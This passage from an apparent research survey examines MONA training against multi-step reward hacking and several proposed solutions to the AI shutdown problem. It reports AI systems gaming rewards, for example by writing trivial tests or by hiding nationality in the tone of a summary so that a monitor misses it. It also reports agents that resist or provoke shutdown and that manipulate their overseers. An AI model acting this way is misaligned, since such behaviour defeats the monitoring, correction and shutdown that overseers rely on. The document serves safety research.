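An agent can still learn to prepare for later steps if the overseer understands why the preparation is useful. But it gets no credit for the later success of a strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. This is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which two or more steps together earn a reward that none would earn alone. They prove that a MONA agent taking an action has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. So it still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

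The simplest of the three MONA experiments is a gridworld in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and get a reward of 2 instead of 1. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so even a ten-step detour to block the camera would reduce it by only 0.10. Agents with a long training horizon learned to block the camera, but MONA agents did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data for neural-network agents that ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

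The other two experiments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rewarded the tests for being correct but didn't check whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of the training reward but did better on high-quality tests that the experimenters had held back.

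In the second, the model summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve it. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the information in its tone, which the monitor almost entirely failed to detect. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion, and its later decision followed the tone.

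A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. A model that ignored nationality could be right at most 70% of the time, so it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model reached about that level, and the ordinary model exceeded it. MONA therefore had a large safety tax in measured reward but none in what the experimenters wanted, because the ordinary model earned its extra reward by discriminating.

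The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. In a variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the copy's success as the approval score for the summary. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible, even when checking its result would be easier and more accurate.

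Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the gridworld with a simple model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best version, the agent never blocked the camera but did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that has barely learned the task has little opportunity to cheat at it, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence of safety. The result does suggest that a good overseer may be hard to build, even for a four-by-four grid.

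MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. In theory, how much performance is lost depends on the overseer's foresight. If approval matches how well a given expert would do from each position, the MONA agent performs at least as well as that expert, and with perfect foresight from the overseer, it performs as well as any agent could.

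MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that need only one step. The programming model, for example, could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers must therefore keep each step small enough that an overseer can judge it and the agent can't do serious harm within it. MONA also doesn't remove an agent's ability to plan. A language model has already learned from human writing how people carry out long schemes, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that it might follow one that its training never rewarded. A short training horizon is different from neutrality about how long the agent runs, a separate proposal that lets the agent plan far ahead.

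In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it before it did much damage. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes that advice look less safe. Nobody has established that ordinary training taught those agents that long schemes earn reward, but if it did, MONA would have removed that lesson.

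### Comparing the costs

The table shows what each method gives up. The first two rows are calculated from the examples above, and the others come from experiments.

| Method and task | Performance without it | Performance with it | Unwanted behaviour, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing: office report | 95% finished | 80% finished | Disables the stop; leaves it alone only if it considers ordinary plans first |
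| Quantilizing, q = 0.01: using the best plan, which people find once in a million attempts | Always uses it | Uses it at most once in 10,000 attempts | No limit on harm; at most 100 times the trusted distribution's harm |
| Overseer penalty, 10% target: text adventure (Overman and Bayati) | Reward of 54.0 | Reward of 49.0 | 21.5%; 10.9% |
| Overseer penalty, 5% target: software repair (Overman and Bayati) | 29.0% fixed | 14.3% fixed | 55.0%; 5.0% |
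| MONA: loan decisions (Farquhar and colleagues) | Reward above 0.4 | Reward of about 0.4 | Uses nationality; does not |
| MONA, perfect overseer: camera gridworld (Heath) | 7.7% intended behaviour | 99.9% intended behaviour | 91.5%; 0% |
| MONA, learned overseer: camera gridworld (Heath) | 7.7% intended behaviour | 11.9% intended behaviour | 91.5%; 0% |

Attainable utility preservation isn't in the table because how much task reward the agent loses under it depends so heavily on the environment. In the off-switch gridworld, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so a safe agent had to give up the whole task. In environments with a harmless route, the agent could avoid the side effect and still earn the full task reward.

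*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, predicts that making an agent optimise less strongly would reduce its performance too much, because this restricts all of its planning, harmless or not. It is more positive about short training horizons, which need not reduce performance on short tasks. For tasks that require new ideas, the calculations for quantilizing support the prediction about weaker optimisation. They don't support it for routine work, where a typical one of the best 1% of human attempts would be very good.

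The second judgement is harder to extend to long tasks. A MONA agent depends on an overseer who can see where each step leads, which gets harder as projects get longer and agents come to know more than their overseers. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with language models lasted only two steps, so we can't tell from them how much the method would reduce performance over a month.

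## Why is it hard to design an agent that accepts shutdown?

Satisficing, quantilizing and short training horizons can weaken an agent's reasons to resist shutdown, but they don't give it a reason to accept correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four requirements for an agent that does accept it:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
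- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least reports the fault.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents.

An agent can obey its shutdown button and still fail these requirements, for example by ignoring a loose wire in the button or by launching a helper program that has no button. Soares and colleagues think that failing to make an agent corrigible is reason enough to abandon a project.

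They don't expect penalties for manipulation to work, because the agent would look for ways around the penalties, and they think running such a search is already a mistake, even if it fails. They point out that nobody fixes a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Instead, they want an agent that has no incentive to resist shutdown.

Soares and colleagues study a small part of corrigibility called the shutdown problem. An agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if they press the button and otherwise do its normal job as well as it can. It should neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and any agents it builds should obey the button too. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that meets all these requirements.

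Even defining shutdown is hard. If the agent is running heavy machinery on a building site, stopping everything at once could endanger people nearby. If shutting down includes dismantling what the agent has built, parts of the agent may need to keep running for days.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

The simplest approach is to give shutdown a value of its own. In the earlier example, finishing the task is worth 1 to the agent, the chance of shutdown is 10%, and the agent loses 0.02 by interfering with the switch. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent disables the switch. If shutdown is worth 2, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, but getting somebody to press it is worth 1.98. The agent might then do something alarming so that its programmers shut it down.

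A value of 1 removes both incentives, but only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If its task becomes more valuable, it has a reason to prevent shutdown again. Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong developed, deals with this by adjusting the value of shutdown as the agent's prospects change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is

Button not pressed: U_N

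Button pressed: U_S + E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

Here U_N is the utility for the normal task, U_S is a utility that rewards shutting down properly, and a is the agent's first action. The two added terms are expected values given that action. One compensates the agent for what it would have achieved without the shutdown, and the other cancels what it expects to get from U_S. The agent therefore expects the same utility whether or not anybody presses the switch. In the example, leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, and disabling it is worth 0.98, so the agent leaves it alone. If somebody presses the switch, the agent shuts down because U_S still determines what it does next.

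The same compensation removes any motive to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software to control the machinery on a building site. Software that obeys the button takes slightly longer to write, so the project is worth 0.999 with obedient software and 1 with disobedient software. The designers have set U_S at 0 if everything stops safely and at −1,000 if the machinery keeps going. With obedient software, the agent expects 0.999 whether or not anybody presses the button. With disobedient software, it expects 1 if nobody presses the button, and −1,000 + 1 + 1,000 = 1 if somebody does, so it writes the disobedient software. A larger penalty would not change this, because the compensation would increase by the same amount.

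Soares and colleagues found another problem, in which the agent uses the shutdown button to avoid bad news. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it instead builds a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected utility of the unpressed case is then 10, and the agent receives the same amount as compensation when the button is pressed after tails. It builds the arm because it then expects 10 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that its programmers would press the button.

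A designer may be able to fix this second problem by having the agent consider what its actions would cause, instead of what an unpressed button would indicate. The building-site problem is harder, because the agent has to be indifferent to shutdown to behave normally until it happens, and an indifferent agent won't maintain its button. The designer could give the agent a motive to maintain the button, but would then have to decide how much of its normal work the agent should give up to do so.

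### Deferring to somebody who knows better

Utility indifference compensates the agent for a press of the shutdown button, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the press as information about what the human wants. The robot's objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act on a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

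Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows the plan's true value, she will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working.

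The reason depends on the human's decision being connected to the plan's value. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Now suppose that she gets it wrong a fraction e of the time, stopping good plans and allowing bad ones. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This is positive as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time. If she errs more often, the robot switches itself off, because acting is still worth −2. It would override her only if it were more confident in its plan. The table shows how its choice changes as its confidence grows, with the same values of +10 and −20.

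| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acting immediately | Deferring to a human who never errs | Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | Any errors at all |

If the human errs 10% of the time, the robot stops deferring when it is about 95% sure of its plan. A robot that is certain of its plan gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect human, and it overrides anyone who might make a mistake. People sometimes want this behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

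They assume a more realistic kind of error, in which the human is less likely to choose wrongly when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π is the probability that the human lets the plan go ahead, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the plan's value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how well her choices track the plan's value. The second is what the robot would lose if the switch worked at random, like a lightning strike. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

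Designers can make a robot defer more to humans by making it more uncertain, but this can also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its value to the human, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. If that pattern holds outside their simple model, this kind of deference will reduce usefulness most in generalist agents, which have the most options.

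### When the agent knows more than its overseer

In the basic game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that agents sometimes avoid shutdown even when helping perfectly rational humans. Suppose an agent wants to install a software update. It knows whether the computer has a backup, and its operator knows whether the update is reliable, but neither can tell the other. A reliable update is worth 10. An unreliable one is worth 2 if there is a backup and −20 if there isn't. All four combinations are equally likely.

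If the agent always deferred, an operator who knew that the update was unreliable would expect it to be worth (2 − 20)/2 = −9 and would stop it. When there is a backup, this loses an update worth 2. The best joint strategy is for the agent to install the update without asking when it knows there is a backup, and to defer when it knows there isn't. The agent then bypasses its operator half the time, even though both want the same thing and neither has made a mistake. It could solve this problem by mentioning the backup, but a very capable agent may know many things that its overseers can't check or don't have time to understand.

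The philosopher Sven Neth also challenges the game's reassuring conclusion in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025), which Thorstad cites. The conclusion holds only if the agent wants to learn what people prefer and expects their decisions to reveal it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the off switch is the agent's only source of information in their model. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what people prefer, and then decide for itself.

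Uncertainty also protects people only from mistakes about things the agent is unsure of. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants would satisfy people more, so it investigates, but it resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people. The programmers defined satisfaction wrongly, and the agent has no doubts about their definition. To apply the off-switch game here, they would have to make the agent uncertain about the definition as well.

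### Why a preference is enough

Soares and colleagues prove their results for expected-utility maximisers, and competent agents may not be maximisers. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, therefore assumes less. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Its choice affects only the probability that somebody presses the button. If the agent prefers carrying on to shutting down, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. If it prefers shutting down, it will reliably try to cause it. Thornley proves this for any agent that meets six conditions:

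- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It looks at least one step ahead and takes account of what it expects to do next.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button, only about what happens as a result.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind when probability shifts from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive.
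- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

The agent can make the outcome it prefers more likely by influencing the shutdown button, and it has no competing reason to hold back. None of the conditions requires the agent to have a dangerous goal or a wish to survive.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but Thornley argues that a useful agent will usually have one. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long run. Among runs of the same length, it prefers more facts to fewer. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 4 facts in a short run to 2 in a long run, because it prefers 4 to 3 in short runs. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in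 at most 6 of them, so in at least 30 it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

This argument requires complete preferences, so it doesn't apply to an agent with preferential gaps, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Thornley's own proposal for solving the shutdown problem relies on such gaps.

Thornley shows that the time and resources needed to influence the shutdown button only weakly deter patient agents. To be of much use, the fact-finding agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. It will therefore also give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A more patient agent will sacrifice more, so a short horizon would help, though it generally makes agents worse at long tasks.

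To avoid these results, designers have to build an agent that breaks at least one of the conditions, and Thornley looks for a condition that a useful agent could break safely. Breaking the condition that the agent looks at least one step ahead would make it nearly useless. The most natural one to break is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to influence the button, since developers could train it to dislike doing so. But an agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or create a copy of itself that ignores it. The aversion might also be strong enough in every training situation but too weak when the agent sees an unusually good opportunity. Thornley concludes that such training can be at most part of a solution, because nobody understands AI systems well enough to tell a general aversion from a collection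 of specific ones.

### Stopping because somebody asked

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad replies that an agent can prefer to carry on and still prefer to stop if somebody asks. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thornley's setting has no stage where anybody makes a request, and Thorstad adds one before the agent decides what to do about the button.

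A request to shut down can change the agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that wants to avoid the harm will take it seriously. It also makes blocking the button an act of disobedience, which matters to an agent that respects people's wishes. An agent moved by this second reason breaks Thornley's condition that only results matter.

Both effects depend on the agent's values. Suppose one agent values a finished report at 1 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If an urgent request convinces it that carrying on has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, carrying on is worth about 1 − 10 = −9, so it stops. A second agent cares only about the report. It infers from the same request that somebody is probably about to press the button. If its estimate of that chance rises from 10% to 90%, leaving the button alone is worth 0.1 and disabling it is worth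 0.98, so the agent has more reason to resist than it had before the request.

Thorstad accepts that an agent unconcerned with human preferences would not respond as he describes. He argues that people who predict catastrophe have to defend the assumption that agents will be like this. He says an agent that doesn't always do what people want is very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses Thornley's theorem to predict disaster, but it is less reassuring to an engineer who needs to know before deployment which kind of agent the training has produced.

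A conditional preference may also fail to cover what an agent does before the request. An agent that dislikes disobeying, but otherwise wants to carry on, has a reason to prevent people from asking it to stop. Similarly, a dog that always drops food when told to can learn to eat where nobody sees it. Thorstad includes not preventing shutdown requests in his statement of the problem, but his extended model begins with the human's decision to make one. The danger is greatest for agents that have learned obedience as a rule without caring about its purpose, because an agent that valued the information in a request, as in the off-switch game, would want to hear it.

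General benevolence may not make an agent accept shutdown either. *The Veto Variable* considers an agent that wants to increase human welfare and is certain that it knows how. Killing people would defeat this goal, but manipulating the few who can overrule the agent might not. Suppose 8,000 people oversee an agent that serves 8 billion. Even if manipulating them destroyed everything good in their lives, the total loss would be a millionth of the world's welfare. The agent would expect a net gain if freedom from interference added more than a millionth of the most welfare it could achieve.

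The calculation assumes that the agent adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight, that only the overseers suffer, and that the most the agent could achieve equals everyone's combined welfare. It also assumes that the agent sees no value in being corrected. An agent that expected its overseers to catch its mistakes would lose far more by manipulating them. Thorstad's reply therefore works best for an agent that either respects its overseers' wishes for their own sake or doubts its own judgement, and developers would need to specifically instil one of these dispositions.

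### Agents that want to be shut down

In *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an agent whose final goal is to be shut down. If it got access to its own off button, it would press it. The goal also acts as a tripwire, because an agent that worked out how to escape human control would use this ability to shut itself down. The shutdown would harm nobody, and the developers would learn from it that the agent had become capable of escaping.

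Such an agent meets Thornley's conditions and, as his theorem predicts, tries to cause its own shutdown. Thornley counts this as a failure, as do Soares and colleagues, but Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages shutdown when carrying on would be catastrophic. The serious objection, which Soares and colleagues raised, is that the agent might manipulate or frighten people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this at length and argue that it is not so serious.

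The danger of an agent that wants to be shut down probably depends on what it must do to get shut down. To get any work from it, operators would have to keep the shutdown button out of its reach until it finished. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 to the agent, and each hour of waiting reduces this by 0.01. After ten hours of honest work, shutdown would be worth 0.90. If the agent could get its operators to shut it down in one hour by threatening to delete their files, shutdown would be worth 0.99. Making shutdown easy to get would remove the agent's motive to make threats, but also its motive to work. The design is therefore more attractive as a safeguard against an agent that has become too capable than as a way to run one on long projects.

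### Ranking shutdown above everything else

Penalties and compensation both fail because the agent can trade obedience against success. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes ways to prevent some of these trades. It models the shutdown problem as a version of the assistance game, the broader framework behind the off-switch game, in which an AI helps a human whose preferences it doesn't fully know. Each act has two parts, what the agent does and whether it shuts down. The human sends an instruction about shutdown, and the agent can block its shutdown or cause it. When the human has asked for shutdown, blocking must always be worse than some other choice.

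Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to defer, and incomplete preferences avoid the conclusion of Thornley's argument about the fact-finding agent. A third approach, non-Archimedean utilities, gives some values absolute priority over others. With ordinary utilities, enough of one good can always make up for a loss of another, which is why a tampering penalty of 0.10 stopped working when the task's value rose from 1 to 10. If the agent instead compares its options first by whether they respect a shutdown request, and considers its task only to break ties, no task is valuable enough to justify blocking the button.

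Giving the shutdown button absolute priority causes trouble when the agent is uncertain whether the button will work. Suppose one plan finishes the agent's report and leaves a 99.9999% chance that the button works, while another finishes nothing and leaves a 99.99991% chance. The agent will choose the second plan. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A designer could tell the agent to ignore differences below some small threshold, but the agent could then accept many small risks to the button in return for better results, and those risks would add up.

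The priority must also survive changes to the agent, including those made by an attacker who gains control of its code. No program can decide whether every possible altered agent will stay safe indefinitely, for much the same reason that no program can decide whether every other program will eventually stop. A program can, in principle, check whether an agent stays safe for a fixed number of steps. Developers would have to keep repeating this check on an agent that runs for months and writes its own helper programs, and the agent would have to allow them to do so.

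## Can an agent be trained not to care how long it runs?

If any preference about shutdown gives an agent a reason to interfere with its shutdown button, a designer could try to build an agent without such preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory's length is how long the agent runs before it receives a shutdown signal. An office agent that satisfied POST would prefer an eight-hour run that produced more finished reports to an eight-hour run that produced fewer. But it would have no preference between any eight-hour run and any ten-hour run, however many reports each produced.

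Thornley intends this as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to give an agent the right goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. These two aims are complicated to teach because they depend on what people want. For example, an agent that avoids an early shutdown is resisting if it does so by manipulating its user, but not if it does so by doing good work. Checking whether two runs had the same length is much easier.

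### A lack of preference that survives improvements

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered both, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. A random choice can come from indifference, which ends with any improvement to one of the options, or from a preferential gap, which can persist after a small improvement, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

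Indifference wouldn't be enough, because any small change in the agent's prospects would give it a reason to prevent or cause its own shutdown. An ordinary gap wouldn't be enough either, because a person's gap would presumably close if somebody added a million dollars to the egg. POST requires a gap that no improvement can close, so the agent would choose at random even between 3 coins in a short run and 5 million coins in a long one.

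### From random choices to accepting shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between run lengths need not resist shutdown half the time, because an agent in the real world never chooses a length outright. Whatever it does, it might be shut down early or late, so its options are lotteries over lengths. A competent agent won't give any length a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence could then raise that probability.

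If the agent's preferences meet three further conditions, POST extends to these lotteries, so the agent has preferences only between lotteries with exactly the same possible lengths. Thornley adds a principle that he expects competent agents to follow: an agent that has no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, if an ice-cream shop picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

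Together these imply a condition called Neutrality, that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between run lengths. If one option is better than another at some run length and at least as good at every other length, the agent chooses it, however probable each length is. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips and can use one paperclip's worth of effort to resist shutdown.

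| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips in a short run | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in a long run | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of a long run | 10% | 90% |
| Average number of paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown, but a neutral agent allows it, because not resisting gives one more paperclip whether the agent runs for a short or a long time. Thornley thinks the same reasoning covers almost every real case, since the time, energy and computing power an agent spends on resisting can't go into its work.

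Neutrality doesn't settle choices where one option is better in a short run and the other in a long run, which includes most investments. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 immediately and nothing later, or nothing immediately and $3 later if it is still running. Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, that covers such cases. Let u(X, l) be the expected utility of option X if the run has length l, and p(l | X) the probability of that length if the agent chooses X. The two kinds of agent then maximise different sums:

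Expected-utility maximiser: Σ p(l | X) × u(X, l)

Neutrality+ agent: Σ u(X, l)

The quick dollar scores 1 at both lengths, for a total of 2. The investment scores 0 in a short run and 3 in a long one, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

To derive this, Thornley first has the designers train the agent to be indifferent between certain even gambles, which fixes how much a dollar in a short run counts against a dollar in a long run. Suppose the dollars count equally. The proof then compares the investment with a slightly worse one that yields nothing in a short run and $2.50 in a long run. By Neutrality, the agent prefers the investment. Moving $1.25 of the worse one's payoff from the long run to the short run gives $1.25 at each length, and the agent is indifferent to this change because the dollars count equally. The result pays more than the quick dollar at both lengths, so by Neutrality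 the agent prefers it to the quick dollar. If the agent's preferences are transitive, it must therefore prefer the investment to the quick dollar.

Such an agent acts like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect how long it will run. It may know exactly how to delay its shutdown, but it ignores the probabilities of different run lengths when it chooses. Designers can also give dollars more weight at some run lengths than at others, so that the agent plans as if early shutdowns were rare.

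### Paying less for repeated lengths

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce an agent that always picks the best-paid length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, use a different reward, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent goes through the same environment many times in a series, without remembering its earlier runs. In run number i, a coin of value c earns

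λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect at that length, removes the advantage of lengths that offer more coins.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible run lengths, and the agent's first two runs were both long. In the third run, collecting everything earns 0.9 if the run is long and about 1.11 if it is short. Switching would earn more, but the agent can't remember its earlier runs, so its best policy is to choose a length at random each time and then collect as much as it can.

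Thornley and colleagues measure the two halves of this behaviour separately. If L is the length of a run and C the value of the coins collected, the scores are

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × E(C | L = l) / max E(C | L = l)

The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two possible lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. The usefulness score is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it chose. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes DReST reward over a series of two or more runs also maximizes both scores.

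### From gridworlds to language models

In the main gridworld, a run lasts four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents trained with an ordinary reward learned to press the button almost every time and scored 0.199 for neutrality and 0.936 for usefulness. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and scored 0.995 for neutrality and 0.900 for usefulness.

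A developer of a real agent wouldn't know exactly how much the agent could achieve at each length (m), so Thornley and colleagues also ran a version without dividing by m. The coin at one length was worth 1, and they varied the value of the coin at the other. The neutrality score stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. DReST can therefore tolerate fairly large errors in estimating m.

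These agents stored a separate set of action probabilities for every situation, which is possible only in a tiny world. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms and tested them in gridworlds they hadn't seen. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while ordinary agents scored 0. For usefulness, the DReST agents scored 0.74 with both algorithms and the ordinary agents scored 0.67 and 0.64, although the ordinary agents had done better in the training gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from fitting those gridworlds too closely.

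They also trained four open language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. On 7 October 2026, they announced that the order of the answer options had partly caused their earlier language-model results. They had rerun the experiments with larger models, put the options in random order and let the models reason briefly before answering. A typical training prompt describes a task, and the model chooses when to shut down and how well to work. For example, the options might be an analysis scoring 5 or 3 after 50,000 steps, or one scoring 9 or 7 after 100,000. The model should choose at random between the 5 and the 9, and never choose the 3 or the 7.

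On new tasks of this kind, the DReST models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, compared with at most 0.06 for models trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues estimated each score from eight answers, so even perfectly random choices would have scored only about 0.90. Usefulness scores were at least 0.99. Most of the randomness remained when the options stayed in the same order.

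The more important test was whether the models would accept lower scores to make an early shutdown less likely, a choice their training had not covered. In one prompt, a model has a 35% chance of a long run, and its work will score 3 in a short run or 9 in a long one. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of a long run to 75% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. This raises the average score from 5.1 to 5.5, so a maximiser writes the script. A neutral model never would, because the script lowers the score at both lengths. The table shows how often the models took such actions. The last two columns come from a follow-up test in which the average gain was smaller.

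| Model | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST reduced the behaviour in every model, and not just by making answers more random. Random answers would push the rates towards 50%, but two of the models fell below 50% in the follow-up test. And the DReST models still influenced their shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so raised their score at one length without lowering it at the other.

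But the rates are far from zero. In the main test, models that had learned to choose between lengths fairly randomly still paid to change the odds about two thirds of the time or more, although an agent with no preference between lengths has no reason to pay. Thornley expects competent agents to avoid this without special training. These models may not be competent enough for his principle to apply, or ordinary training may not teach it. Cullen and colleagues tested only single answers to written scenarios, and plan to try agents that work with real software.

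### What neutrality costs

Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 10. An agent that chooses each half the time averages 5.5 coins, while one that always chooses the long run gets 10. Both score 1 for usefulness, because each collects every coin available at the length it chose. If the long run yields 1,000 coins instead, the first agent averages 500.5 and still scores 1. With two lengths, choosing at random loses at most half the coins the agent could have collected, but with ten equally likely lengths and nearly all the coins in the longest, it loses almost 90%.

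In response to Cullen and colleagues, Thorstad objects that an agent that is neutral about how long it runs will do its best at each length but ignore that it could choose a better length. He compares it to somebody who reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying his taxes or he won't, and that in both cases he would be better off keeping the money. His reasoning overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad argues that longer runs are often better because the agent can use the time to do more good. He regards the loss of that good as a high safety tax, which developers may be accepting because they have overestimated how strongly agents will resist shutdown.

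Thornley and colleagues say that the "shutdownability tax" in their gridworld is small, but they count only the extra training needed to reach a high usefulness score. They chose not to define usefulness as the average number of coins collected, because an agent that maximized that average would have to prefer longer runs and might therefore resist shutdown. That is a good reason to want agents to score well on their measure, but the coins those agents fail to collect are still a loss.

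Thornley also discusses a case much like the tax dodger's, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. You might refuse because you would rather keep the $10 whether or not somebody smashes your windshield. That is a mistake, because you would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a broken one. A POST agent has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so by its own standards it makes no mistake, which answers the charge that it reasons badly. But the user still bears the loss, because the user prefers 10 coins to 1.

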